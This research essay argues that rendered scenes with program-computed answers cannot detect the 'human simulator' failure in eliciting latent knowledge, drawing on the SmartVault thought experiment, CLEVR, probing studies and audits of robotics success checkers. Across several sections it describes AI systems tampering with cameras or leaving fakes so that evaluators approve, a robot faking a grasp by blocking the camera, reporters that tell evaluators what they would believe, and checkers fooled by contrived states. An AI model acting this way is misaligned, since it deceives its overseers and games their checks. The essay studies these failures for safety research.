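# Why scenes with renderer-checked answers do not test the human-simulator failure in eliciting latent knowledge

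## Reporters, human simulators and rendered scenes

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, even when the people asking cannot check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center named the problem and introduced its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021).

Whether a variable is latent depends on who is asking. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, restate the problem using causal diagrams and call a variable latent when the questioner does not observe it directly. In one example, a drone streams camera images and laser range measurements to its operator. The operator receives every laser point but cannot interpret them, while the AI system on the drone may infer the shapes and distances of nearby objects fairly well. So the system can infer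 things the questioner cannot, even when both have the same data.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. Its sensors and actuators are too intricate for a person to operate well, so the owner has an AI system control the actuators. The main part of that system is a predictor, a trained model that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge whether forecast footage looks good, and another model learns to predict their judgements. A search procedure then checks many action sequences for one whose footage should earn approval.

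Approval depends on the footage, not on the diamond itself. A plan too complicated for anyone to follow might swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or interfere with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the theft. The predicted footage would look fine, so the vault would carry out the plan. Christiano and colleagues agree that extra cameras are worth having, but a sufficiently sophisticated plan could defeat those too, and they want a method that works in the worst case.

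The predictor, however, has to predict the footage accurately. If it correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond because the plan tampers with the camera, then the tampering must be represented somewhere in its internal values, called latents. Christiano and colleagues propose reading these latents with a reporter. This component shares the part of the predictor's computation that works out what will happen, then answers a question such as "Is the diamond in the room?" instead of generating a video. An evaluator who got the answer "no" could reject the plan without knowing how the theft would work.

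The simplest way to train a reporter is to have people answer questions about easy cases and train it to give the same answers. In these cases, a weak AI system runs the actuators, a person can follow everything by eye, and any tampering is obvious. The developers hope that the reporter will still answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow.

### Two reporters that agree on the easy cases

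To see what the reporter might learn instead, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of the variables that point to it. Together the rules determine the probability of every combination of values, so anyone who observes some of the variables can infer how probable each value of the others is.

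In the predictor's net, the known variables are the opening footage and the actions. The predictor infers the rest, which may include the voltage on a wire as well as the later footage. The person's net contains variables that mean something to a person. Someone who has seen the opening footage, the actions and the later footage infers the values of those variables and reads the answer off them. Christiano and colleagues use these nets as a test case, on the principle that a training method meant for the worst case should not fail in so simple a world. They do not believe that a real model would reason through one tidy net.

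The desired reporter, the direct translator, converts the values that the predictor has inferred into values for the person's variables. Suppose the predictor has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, and the person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator searches the points until it finds the diamond, picks the matching value, and uses it to answer the question.

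The feared reporter is the human simulator. It takes from the predictor's net only what a person would see: the opening footage, the actions and the forecast of the later footage. It then reasons from that material as the person would and reports the person's conclusion. The predictor's latents may contain a full record of the theft, but the human simulator does not use it.

The table compares the two on the question "Is the diamond in the room?", supposing that the predictor itself has the facts right.

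| What happens in the vault | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal in plain view | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries it off in front of the camera | It is gone | No | No |
| A robber takes it and covers the lens with an obvious photograph | It is gone | No | No |
| A robber leaves a convincing fake in its place | It is there | No | Yes |
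| The diamond stays, but a camera fault erases it from the picture | It is gone | Yes | No |

They part only in the last two rows, where the footage fools the person, and the easy training cases contain no such rows.

Given a question *q*, the direct translator answers T(*q*, *z*) from the latents *z*, and the human simulator answers H(*q*, *o*) from *o*, what a person would see. The training labels come from a person, so they are also H(*q*, *o*), and a perfect human simulator matches all of them. The direct translator matches the labels for which T(*q*, *z*) = H(*q*, *o*), which is all of them if neither the person nor the predictor went wrong during training. Both reporters then have the same training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so the loss does not favor either. A single mistaken label would give the human simulator the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistake.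 Christiano and colleagues mostly leave such mistakes aside, since they find the problem hard enough without them, and go on to try richer datasets and penalties on bad reporters.

Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as an instance of the failure only if the system understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the system knows it is wrong. A direct translator can also give a wrong answer when the predictor is wrong. Friedl and colleagues mark this difference by separating truthfulness, saying what is true, from honesty, which they define as giving the answer that one's own beliefs make most probable.

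Friedl and colleagues also describe a more general kind of reporter, the evaluation simulator, which answers with whatever the evaluating mechanism would judge true. The human simulator is the case in which that mechanism is a person. In one of their examples, developers train a system to label code as correct or incorrect, using an engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict was right, the system may have learned to predict the engineer's verdicts rather than whether the code is correct. The difference will appear only on code with faults that the engineer would miss.

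The direct translator is easy to write for a diamond and a grid of positions, but in general it may be very hard. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the 2021 work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Nobody has a general method for building this map under ontology mismatch, when the predictor's variables correspond in no simple way to human concepts.

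### Coloured blocks, renderers and probes

Nobody in the SmartVault story can look up where the diamond really is, but somebody could if the picture of the vault were computer-generated. The *Introduction* to the textbook on the program pbrt defines rendering as producing an image from the description of a 3D scene, and a renderer is a program that does this. The description, or scene state, lists the objects with their positions and materials, the lights, and the camera.

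For *CLEVR* (2016), Johnson, Li and colleagues made 100,000 images of coloured objects in this way. For each image, their code lists three to ten objects and gives each one a shape (cube, sphere or cylinder), one of two sizes, one of eight colours, a material (shiny metal or matte rubber) and a position on the ground. The rendering program Blender then turns the list into a picture, with small random shifts of the lights and camera. An appendix to *Learning by Asking Questions* (2017) prints the stored list for one such image. The list includes a large green metal cube, turned by 194 degrees, and a large purple sphere at the coordinates (−2.36, −2.57, 0.70).

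The official answers come from the same list. Each question in CLEVR has an annotation program that computes the answer from the scene state, without using the picture. For "How many red things are there?" the program takes all the objects, keeps the red ones and counts them. Even a loose word like "behind" has an exact meaning. Johnson and colleagues project the camera's line of sight onto the ground, and one object is behind another if it lies further along that line.

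To find out whether a trained model's latents encode a fact from the scene state, researchers use a probe, a small model trained to predict one variable from the latents. A linear probe computes *w*·*z* + *b*, a weighted sum of the latents *z* plus a constant. Researchers fit *w* and *b* on scenes for which they know the answer, without changing the large model, and then measure how well the probe works on other scenes. A probe on a predictor's latents is in effect a small reporter that answers only one question.

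Wang and Gao (2026) give a recent example with blocks in *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*. They rendered 1,000 scenes as short videos, recorded the shape, colour, size and position of every object, and probed two models that take both images and text. In one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probe for shape was almost always right, while the probe for an object's *x*-coordinate did slightly worse than always guessing the average position. The result for colour is less clear, because the main text reports near-perfect accuracy but the appendix reports 51 per cent, where chance is 12.5 per cent.

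High probe accuracy shows that information can be extracted from a model, but not what role the information has in it. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) ran a simulation with two known variables. A linear probe could recover both almost perfectly from an untrained network with random weights once the network was about 100 units wide, and it did no better on a trained network. The networks differed in how much of the variation in their features the two variables could explain, which was about 99 per cent in a network trained with a penalty on large weights and about 20 per cent in the random one.

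### Why researchers like rendered scenes

The first attraction of rendered scenes is that their answers are exact. Christiano and colleagues remark that they would be in better shape with a ground-truth label in place of a human judgement, and the scene state provides one for every question that has an annotation program. Which questions such labels can cover is a separate matter, but where they are available, a tired or gullible human labeller cannot introduce errors into them.

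Data are also easy to produce. CLEVR has almost a million questions, more than 853,000 of them distinct, and anyone who wants more can run the code again. *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) provides a rendering pipeline that produces images on demand from 2,618 realistic 3D models of objects, whereas earlier collections often consisted of a fixed set of images.

Generating scenes with code also gives researchers more control. In photographs, things that researchers want to study separately tend to occur together. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a system that correctly answers "What covers the ground?" because people mostly ask this about pictures with snow in them. When code generates the scenes and the questions, designers can remove many such giveaways and check that they have. On CLEVR questions about an object's colour, a system without access to the image scored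 close to 12.5 per cent, the score expected from guessing among eight colours.

A renderer also lets researchers change one variable and hold the rest fixed. Galella and colleagues tested 20 image-recognition models using their pipeline, which has separate settings for nine properties of the background, camera and lighting. They traced most failures to the camera's distance and elevation. Kutluozen and colleagues draw the same layouts in two visual styles to see whether a probe fitted on one style still works on the other.

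Wang and Gao re-rendered 50 of their scenes, shuffling the colours among the objects without moving them, then asked which of two objects was closer to a third. The Qwen model changed its answer in 41.0 per cent of cases, nearly as often as when they shuffled the positions (48.6 per cent), and they conclude that it relies on colour when it should rely on location. But their questions identify objects by colour, as in "the magenta cube". If the wording stayed the same, as their description suggests, it could refer to a different object after the shuffle, and some of the changed answers may have been correct. Recomputing the right answers from the altered scene states would show how many were.

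One could build a small SmartVault from these parts. A predictor learns to forecast footage of rendered blocks, a reporter learns to answer questions from the predictor's latents, and annotation programs supply the answers used to train and grade the reporter. The claim at issue is that such a test does not detect the human-simulator failure, because its exact answers cover only questions that the designers defined and can check. A high score would usually be equally consistent with an honest reporter and one that simulates a human.

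## What a renderer can and cannot verify

A renderer *R* turns a scene state *s* into an image *x* = *R*(*s*), and an annotation program *g* turns the same state into an official answer *y* = *g*(*s*). A question is renderer-checkable if a test's designers have such a program for it and accept the program's output as the truth in every scene they use.

The program *g* takes *s* as its input, not *x*, so it can answer questions that can't be answered from the picture. For example, a coin under an upturned cup is in the list of objects even though none of it is visible. Johnson and colleagues kept such cases out of CLEVR by placing objects so that each is at least partly visible.

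The answers are exact in that the same scene state always produces the same answer. Whether that is the answer people have in mind when they ask the question depends on how *g* is written.

### One table, three kinds of question

In an example rendered scene, a toy car sits on a table, facing the camera. A red mug stands to the right of the car in the picture, and a leaning stack of three blocks hides part of the mug. A lamp lights the table from above.

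The scene state stores the answers to some questions, such as the colour of the mug or the position and angle of the car, so *g* only has to look them up. CLEVR stores the word "red", but if a renderer stores a colour as three numbers, the designers must decide where red ends and orange begins before *g* can answer.

Other answers are not in the list, but someone can write code to compute them from it. To find out how much of the mug the blocks hide, a program can render the mug alone and count its pixels, then count how many remain visible with the blocks in place. If the counts are 12,000 and 9,000, the blocks hide a quarter of the mug's area in the picture. Finding the hidden share of the mug's whole surface would require different code and give a larger number, because the back of the mug is out of sight in both renderings.

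"Is the mug to the left of the car?" also has a computed answer. Johnson and colleagues note that the meaning of such words depends on viewpoint and context as well as positions. They found it hard to generate questions that matched ordinary usage, so they settled on the camera-based rule. By that rule, the mug is to the right of the car. But the car faces the camera, so someone who imagines sitting in it would say the mug is on the left. The official answer also changes when the camera moves. *Visual Question Answering From Another Perspective* (2022) extends CLEVR with 20 views of each scene and keeps only the 44 of CLEVR's 90 question templates that involve spatial relations, to focus on answers that depend on the viewpoint.

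CLEVR's answers are exact partly because the dataset leaves out ambiguous cases. It keeps small margins between the centres of objects in the image, which makes borderline cases of "left" and "behind" rarer. It also excludes questions such as "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" when the scene has several such cubes.

"Is the stack stable?" takes more work to check, because a renderer can draw the blocks without knowing their weight or the friction between them. The designers would have to add these values and run a physics simulation. They might then call the stack stable if no block moves more than a centimetre in two seconds, although a stack that falls after three seconds would pass that test.

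For the last kind of question, such as whether the scene on the table looks staged, nobody has defined an answer. The scene state contains everything that went into the picture, but it has no entry for "staged", and there is no agreed way to compute one. The designers could count how many objects line up, or show the picture to a hundred people and store the majority's verdict. The resulting label would describe alignment or those people's opinion, and the designers would have to decide whether to accept it as an answer to the original question.

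A renderer can check both stored and computed answers. Which questions it can check depends on what programs people have written, so a question can become checkable when someone writes a program to compute its answer and the designers adopt it.

### Stored values depend on the description

Looking up a stored value seems to involve the least judgement, but the list itself is only one way to describe a scene. Take the brightness of a matte surface. If light reaches it directly from the lamp, its brightness in the image is

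brightness = reflectance × illumination,

where reflectance is the share of the incoming light that the surface sends back. A patch of the mug with reflectance 0.6 under illumination 0.5 has brightness 0.3. So does a patch with reflectance 0.3 under illumination 1.0. The scene states differ, but the pixels are the same.

Researchers who try to recover reflectance and illumination from a picture constantly find that more than one combination fits. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) notes that a bright pixel may come from a highly reflective surface in moderate light or from a less reflective one in strong light. *Texture-aware Intrinsic Image Decomposition with Model- and Learning-based Priors* (2025) notes that one can always get another valid answer by raising the illumination and lowering the reflectance, and adds a fixed reference level to rule this out.

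The ambiguity extends to colour. *Discontinuous Prior-Mode Sections and the Geometry of Ambiguity in Intrinsic Image Decomposition* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses The Dress, a 2015 photograph that some people see as blue and black and others as white and gold. Each reading fits the pixels if the viewer assumes a suitable colour for the light.

Chen and colleagues also tested a model that estimates reflectance on 1,998 rendered indoor scenes with known true reflectance. They shifted each image's colour temperature to make it look warmer or cooler, and measured how much the model's estimates changed. The estimates tended to be worse where they changed more. The correlation was 0.41 after allowing for sensitivity to brightness and saturation, whose correlations with the error were 0.087 and 0.021. This fits the idea that the model goes wrong where the answer depends on the assumed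 colour of the light. The evidence from a second model is weaker, because Chen and colleagues tested it on only 100 images and the difference between colour temperature and brightness was not statistically significant.

A model may also store the product of surface colour and shading without separating the two. Gaussian splatting, for example, represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs fitted to photographs. *VeilGS* (2026) explains that in the usual version, a blob's colour describes how that point looks, including how dark it is, so the model can store a surface in shadow as a dark surface. *VeilGS* splits this colour into surface colour and shading. Many splits give the same product, so the method needs extra assumptions, such as that neighbouring points have similar surface colours and that shading is grey.

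This matters when researchers look for a stored variable in a predictor's latents. A predictor can forecast pictures under a fixed lamp using only the product of reflectance and illumination. If every test scene has the same illumination *L*, a linear probe can recover the reflectance by dividing the product by *L*, and the predictor will appear to have represented reflectance itself. If the lamp varies and the latents contain only the product, the probe will fail, even though the latents contain everything the predictor needed for its pictures. A reporter's wrong answer about reflectance would then not count as the failure that Christiano and colleagues describe, because the latents would not contain the right answer.

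### Two recent uses of rendered truth

Researchers can also use a renderer to search for different scenes that a vision model responds to in the same way. *MRD* (Beilharz and Wallis, 2025) calls such scenes metamers, a term from the study of colour vision, and searches for them with a differentiable renderer, which computes how a small change to each value in the scene state would change the image.

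The experiments start with a target scene, for example a dragon seen from 25 camera positions, and record a vision network's activations (its internal values) for those views. A second scene starts with a sphere in place of the dragon. A search then repeatedly adjusts the sphere's surface to bring the network's activations closer to those for the dragon, while the lighting stays the same. In separate runs, the shape stays fixed and the search adjusts the material.

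Beilharz and Wallis decide when two scenes count as metamers by first running a search that matches the target's pixels directly and recording how similar the network's activations become. A search that matches activations succeeds if it reaches at least that similarity. Across six networks, their results tables list 20 successes in 24 material runs and 15 in 72 shape runs. Fourteen of the 15 shape successes came from the network VGG and a perceptual similarity score built on it, and none came from CLIP or DINOv2.

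An image can pass this test without having nearly identical activations. One dragon counts as a metamer for VGG with a similarity of only 0.578, because the pixel-matching run reached 0.519. The search with ResNet produced a spiky blob that looks nothing like a dragon to a person. Its similarity was 0.972, but it failed the test because the pixel-matching run had reached 0.994. Beilharz and Wallis still take the blob as a sign that "spiky blobs look like dragons to ResNet". That seems plausible given the high similarity, though the blob does not meet their own definition of a metamer.

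The scene states verify that the two objects differ in shape, and by how much. They do not verify whether the blob looks like a dragon, which people judged by eye. A failed search is also hard to interpret. Beilharz and Wallis note that rendered images and views from below may differ from the networks' training images, and the search may have stopped too early. If two scenes were perfect metamers, with exactly the same activations, no reporter that read only those activations could answer differently about them, however honest it was.

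*IR3D-Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can write down the scene state itself. Each vision-language model, which takes both images and text, receives a picture from CLEVR and must list the objects with their positions, shapes, colours, sizes and materials. Blender renders the list, and a program pairs each listed object with the one in the original scene whose description is most similar. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

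Most of the models counted the objects well, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.00 for counting. Every model that returned a usable scene scored above 91 out of 100 for colour, size, material and shape. These attribute scores measure how similar the words are, so a wrong word can still earn partial credit.

The models did worse at placing the objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score for spatial relations, 0.55, and GPT-4o scored 0.30. The scoring may account for some of this. Liu and colleagues report that the original and rebuilt scenes use misaligned coordinate systems. They correct for this when they compare positions in the image, but they compute the relations from the 3D positions. Random placement should get about half of the left-right relations right if the program has paired the objects correctly, so 0.30 looks too low for poor perception alone to explain.

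The outlines also overlapped very little. The best model scored 0.11, where 1 is perfect overlap. The numbers in the text are quite different from those in the results table (GPT-4o's overlap is 0.43 in the text and 0.07 in the table), so the ranking of individual models deserves little weight.

IR3D-Bench also shows that a benchmark with a complete scene state may take some of its "truth" from elsewhere. CLEVR's stored lists supply the correct counts, attributes and relations. For the outlines, Liu and colleagues used the image-segmentation model SAM on both the original and the rebuilt objects, although a renderer can produce exact outlines. They had GPT-4o rate overall visual quality from 0 to 5, because no annotation program exists for it. With the renderer's data, one can verify only that a submitted list agrees with the stored one on particular measures. Liu and colleagues want to test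 the broader question of whether the model understands the scene, and a model might know where an object is without being able to give its coordinates in the requested format.

### When the checker and the instruction disagree

Robotics researchers use annotation programs to grade robots in simulation. A typical benchmark gives a policy (the robot's trained controller) an instruction such as "place the mouse on the stand". A success checker then reads the simulator's state and returns success or failure. The checker's designers want to know whether the robot carried out the instruction, but the checker can only test the conditions they coded.

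*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the checkers of 142 tasks in three benchmarks, RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. The paper calls it a phantom success when a checker passes an attempt that does not fulfil the instruction, and a silent failure when it fails an attempt that does. Designers often test a checker on demonstrations by a scripted expert. This shows that the checker accepts one correct way of doing the task, but shows little about how it judges half-finished attempts or other correct solutions.

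Their audit program, SimAudit, looks for the missing cases in four steps:

1. A language-model agent writes down what the instruction requires. Separately, it writes down what the checker's code accepts.
2. The agent proposes up to four situations in which the two should disagree, and predicts the checker's verdict on each.
3. The agent writes a short program that creates the situation in the simulator, using the robot's own movements and simulated physics where possible. It then runs the original checker.
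4. A second model looks at rendered pictures from several angles, without seeing the code, and judges whether the robot has done the task.

The agent proposed 568 situations, and in 183 of them the checker gave the verdict the agent had predicted. About two thirds of these failed the visual review, often because the situation could arise only if the program teleported an object into place. After removing duplicates, Song and colleagues were left with 61 defects in 49 tasks, about a third of the tasks they audited. Two human annotators confirmed all 61 defects, of which 40 were phantom successes and 21 were silent failures.

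In one phantom success, the robot was supposed to put a computer mouse on a stand. The checker tested whether the mouse was within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and whether both grippers had received a command to open, but it did not test the mouse's height. The audit program had the robot hold the mouse 21 cm above the stand, then commanded both grippers to open. The checker returned success on the next simulation step, while the fingers were still closed around the mouse.

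RoboDojo contains an example of a silent failure. The robot had placed a figure 8 correctly, but rotated by a half turn. An 8 looks the same after a half turn, and the instruction did not mention orientation, but the checker required a particular one and returned failure.

The audit also found a version of the problem with the stack of blocks on the table. In a three-block task, the checker passed a stack that was already toppling, because the conditions held when it ran. Within 60 milliseconds the stack was falling and the checker's result had changed to failure, but the benchmark had already recorded a success. In their repaired checkers, Song and colleagues require the conditions to hold for one second. This tests stability better, but somebody had to choose that duration too.

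To see how often such errors affect real policies, they scored the same attempts with the original and repaired checkers. On RoboTwin 2.0, where they ran all 50 tasks, the verdict changed in 3.1 to 5.6 per cent of attempts, depending on the policy. The largest change was on RoboDojo, where the verdict changed in 9.1 per cent of one policy's attempts and its success rate rose from 30.0 to 39.1 per cent. That figure covers only tasks in which the audit had already found a defect, so it overstates the likely effect on the whole benchmark. The ranking of the policies stayed the same on all three benchmarks.

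Errors in some single tasks were much larger than the averages. In a task where the robot had to press a bell, the repaired checker lowered the success rate of a policy called X-VLA from 95 to 20 per cent. It also reclassified every success of another policy, π0.5, as a failure, because the gripper had stopped above the bell without touching it. The simulator was partly at fault, since it reported contact across a gap of up to 2 cm. So an annotation program with a sensible rule can still return a wrong answer if the state it reads is misleading.

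A passing verdict therefore shows that the coded condition held in the simulator's state. It is evidence that the robot carried out the instruction only to the extent that the condition matches the instruction. A reporter trained on such verdicts could learn the coded condition, including its mistakes. CLEVR's questions are much simpler than these tasks, so its programs probably produce fewer unexpected results, but there is still a gap between their rules and what people mean by the words.

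Song and colleagues could find these errors because people can see from a few pictures that a mouse is hanging in the air. They counted a defect only if the disagreement was clear in the rendered views, so their method would miss any checker error that viewers could not notice.

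## What it means that a human cannot check an answer

Whether a person can check an answer depends on what they can see, what they know and how long they have to work it out. Song and colleagues' reviewers could see that the mouse was hanging in the air because they had pictures from several angles. With only one picture, taken from straight above the stand, they might have missed it.

Friedl and colleagues define what a decision-maker can see. The variables that a person or an AI system can directly access when making a decision are observable for that decision, and all others are latent. (A predictor's latents, by contrast, are its own internal values.) Their historical example is Neptune, which is too faint to see with the naked eye. Astronomers inferred its existence and rough position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it remained latent for all of them until September 1846,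 when Johann Galle observed it through a telescope, about one degree from its calculated position. In a causal diagram, the telescope adds an arrow from the planet to Galle's decision.

The same definition applies to developers. In another example from Friedl and colleagues, an AI system answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers receive the same reports, and nobody measures sunshine. The developers can reward a correct answer about rainfall, but they cannot make the reward depend directly on whether the sun was shining. They could do so by buying an instrument that measures sunshine, but Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe every fact they care about.

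Whether a variable is latent or observable does not determine how hard it is to check. Astronomers had good evidence about Neptune before anyone had knowingly seen it. The drone operator in the earlier example sees every laser point but still cannot tell what the drone is flying past. A human may be unable to check an answer because of a bad viewpoint, tampered evidence, evidence that is too hard to interpret, or missing concepts. Separating these four obstacles helps show what a rendered scene can reproduce.

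### A bad viewpoint

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about joint work with DeepMind, gives a real example of the first obstacle. It describes a method in which a person watches two short clips of an AI system's behaviour and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. A model learns to predict these choices, and the system then learns to do what the model predicts the person will prefer. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took one person less than an hour.

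In OpenAI's tests of the method on simulated robots, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding it. The simulator had to track where the hand and the object were, so a short program could have compared the two positions. But the person judged only the picture, and the training used only the person's judgement. In the hanging mouse case, by contrast, the code was wrong and people could see the mistake in the pictures.

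OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The same people could then check something they could not check before. A second camera would probably have worked too.

*When Your AIs Deceive You*, a post about training AI systems on human feedback, uses the grasping robot and the SmartVault to illustrate its main concern, that such training can encourage bad behaviour that looks better to the evaluator than it is. The robot is not an example of a dishonest reporter, because nobody asked the system whether it was holding the object. The post also does not examine whether the system's internal values distinguished a real grasp from an apparent one, and OpenAI gives no figures for how often the trick occurred.

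### Tampered evidence

The camera in the grasping task worked properly but had a poor view. In the SmartVault, a plan can also change the evidence. Christiano and colleagues list several ways in which footage of healthy, happy people could be misleading. The recorded data might not come from the camera, or the camera might be pointing at a moving picture. It might be filming automata built to look like people, or real people whose neurons are controlled by tiny computers. In each case, the footage looks normal only because someone or something has worked to make it so.

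Extra cameras therefore help less here than they do with a bad viewpoint. Even a guard who visits the vault and writes a report is only another sensor, and Christiano and colleagues worry about plans that incapacitate the guard and forge the report.

Tampering may also come to light later, so a label reflects only what the labeller could tell at the time. In one story, a robber steals the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips long after the robber has gone. Someone who judges the footage on the day of the theft will say that the diamond is safe, but will change their mind once the screen has ripped.

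### Evidence that is too hard to interpret

Sometimes a person cannot find the answer even though nothing is hidden, as with the drone's laser points. Friedl and colleagues suggest that an AI system can do better here because it has a better model of how objects produce the readings.

Christiano and colleagues mention encryption as an extreme case. Suppose one person writes a sentence, encrypts it and shows the result to someone just as clever who doesn't have the key. The writer can immediately check an answer about the sentence, but the other person may never recover it, because with good encryption each digit added to the key multiplies the number of keys to try.

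### Missing concepts

A person may also have no concept for the fact. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that explains flu by viruses, while its users believe in miasma, or bad air. The users cannot ask about viruses. They can ask whether there was miasma at a party where ten guests fell ill, but the honest answer is not obvious. Christiano and colleagues would like the system to say yes if the guests caught flu from each other, and no if someone used the guest list to poison them. However, they would not treat a wrong answer as a clear failure, because the idea of miasma is too vague to support definite statements.

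The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is therefore limited to questions that already mean something to the person and have a clear answer for anyone who knew what had happened. The system may describe events as chance if people have no way of asking about them.

This limit still allows thefts whose method nobody could understand. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, Ajeya Cotra explains that a robber might use technology too complicated to explain to a person. Whether the diamond is still in the room would remain part of the problem, because a person can understand the answer.

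Ramana Kumar questioned how it could be unambiguous that a diamond is present if it is ambiguous whether any set of observations would reveal it. The Center replied that it has no precise definition of "unambiguous", but that clear examples are easy to construct. In a toy universe whose workings we understand completely, we can say that the diamond stayed in the room even if nobody inside that universe could find out. Charlie Steiner had a different worry, that what counts as "the same diamond" depends on how people model the world, not just on the diamond itself.

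Kumar's objection is weak for a rendered scene, because the scene state lists the diamond whether or not any camera can show it. Steiner's worry does not apply either, but only because the designers have already decided which entry is the diamond.

### Better labellers and better imitators

To let labellers check more, Christiano and colleagues try three improvements on the original labeller, who only watches the footage and reads the list of actions. For each, they look for a counterexample, a possible world in which training could still produce a reporter that imitates people.

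"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" begins by replacing the observer with a human operator. This trusted person runs the vault's actuators, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera software has 100 vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. An observer checking for tampering thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates this observer will disagree with the operator's label, so training will penalise it. The direct translator will report the tampering and match the label.

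The counterexample is a reporter that does better inference in the human Bayes net. The operator and the observer have the same net, but one person can work out what follows from the evidence more thoroughly than the other. The observer missed the trick only because they never considered vulnerability 9, and would understand it if the operator explained it. Given the same footage and actions, a reporter could check all 100 vulnerabilities in turn, find that the actions exploit number 9, and give the same answer as the operator.

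In the earlier notation, the observer's answer is H(*q*, *o*), where *o* is what a person would see. The new reporter answers H\*(*q*, *o*), the best conclusion it can draw from *o* using the same human concepts. It draws much better conclusions from *o* than the observer does, but it still does not use anything else in the predictor's latents.

This reporter cannot do perfect inference, which would take far too much computation, so it might sometimes fail to detect a trick and get a training label wrong. Christiano and colleagues argue that these errors would not help the direct translator. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will look normal, it must have recognised the vulnerability the operator used, and a reporter doing the best inference it can should be able to recognise it too. If the predictor misses the vulnerability, the direct translator will also miss it. Christiano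 and colleagues acknowledge subtleties in this argument, in particular that the reporter needs enough computation to repeat a search the predictor has already done, so a limit on computation might favour the direct translator.

After training, the two reporters can give different answers. For example, the AI system that runs the vault might find an attack that uses a fact about transistors no human knows to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to a person. The human net has no variable for this fact, so even perfect inference within it would not reveal the attack. H\* answers that the diamond is safe, while the direct translator answers that it is gone. The operator's labels could not have trained the reporter for this case, because a human operator who used such an attack would almost certainly have done so by accident and been as surprised as everyone else.

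Their next improvement is to teach the operator new concepts. AI assistants could run experiments, propose theories and explain them, and the operator could then use what it learns to plan and label harder tricks. To keep the assistants trustworthy, developers might train them only on tasks that can be broken into pieces small enough for a person to judge. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this works perfectly. The new labels would then expose any reporter that reasons only with the operator's old concepts.

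Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network may be a cheaper way to acquire knowledge than anything that resembles science. They compare a powerful successor to AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, with a system that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second might cost much more to train. Because they want a method that adds little to the cost of training the predictor, the assistants may run out of budget before they have taught people everything the predictor has learned. A reporter could then imitate the best-informed human the budget allows, and fail on attacks that this human would not understand. Christiano and colleagues call the premise plausible but do not claim to have shown it. A proof that groups of people doing science can learn anything a network can, at a similar cost, would refute it.

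The last labeller adopts the best-predicting model. A speculative procedure called imitative generalization searches through possible changes to the human's Bayes net, estimates what a person would predict after making each change, and keeps the one that gives the best predictions. The person then operates the vault and answers questions with the improved net. Ideally, the search would add an accurate account of transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged.

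The search selects for nets that predict the footage well, and the best one may have no variable for a diamond. It may also have a variable with that name that no longer stands for a diamond, which is worse if the person does not notice. In either case, called ontology mismatch, the person can forecast the footage as well as the predictor can but doesn't know how to use the net to answer questions about anything else.

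### When the concepts do not match

A simple example of ontology mismatch is a predictor that represents the world as atoms while people think about solid objects. Christiano and colleagues find such examples useful but do not expect mismatches to be so simple. An AI system might instead forecast social trends using principles that do not refer to what individuals want or believe. The researchers worry most about models whose internal variables people would not recognise as concepts.

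Ordinary questions can still have right answers despite a mismatch. In another of their examples, an AI system represents the world as physical fields that change from moment to moment, and someone asks it whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago. If nobody has touched the chair, the system should say yes, even though it has no variable for a lasting object. If someone has secretly swapped the chair for a matching one, it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Somebody still has to work out which patterns in the fields correspond to the right answer.

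All these counterexamples describe what could happen in the worst case, and none is a measurement of a trained model. Christiano and colleagues consider it possible that AI systems will mostly think in familiar concepts. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI system and the developers share the same variables, so their impossibility theorem does not depend on ontology mismatch. They leave open what would count as an honest answer to a question about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the system's model.

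### Having the simulator is not enough

Christiano and colleagues use a thought experiment to consider whether having the complete program behind a world would make all this easy. Aliens who are simulating our universe give us the code, a computer that can run it, and a renderer that turns the result into video of ourselves walking and talking. Humanity might have taken tens of thousands of years to discover the rules in the code. With the code, people might work out within a few years how its variables relate to everyday things, and the right correspondence might seem obvious once they had found it.

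People would still have to find what represents the diamond in the simulation, because the code might contain nothing called "diamond". They could watch the video, label the scenes that seem to contain a diamond, and train a reporter to produce those labels from the simulation's state. But the labels would record how the video looked to people, so the reporter might learn to imitate their judgement of the video. Christiano and colleagues therefore want an account of how people would recognise a correct correspondence for any model they might receive, but they do not have one.

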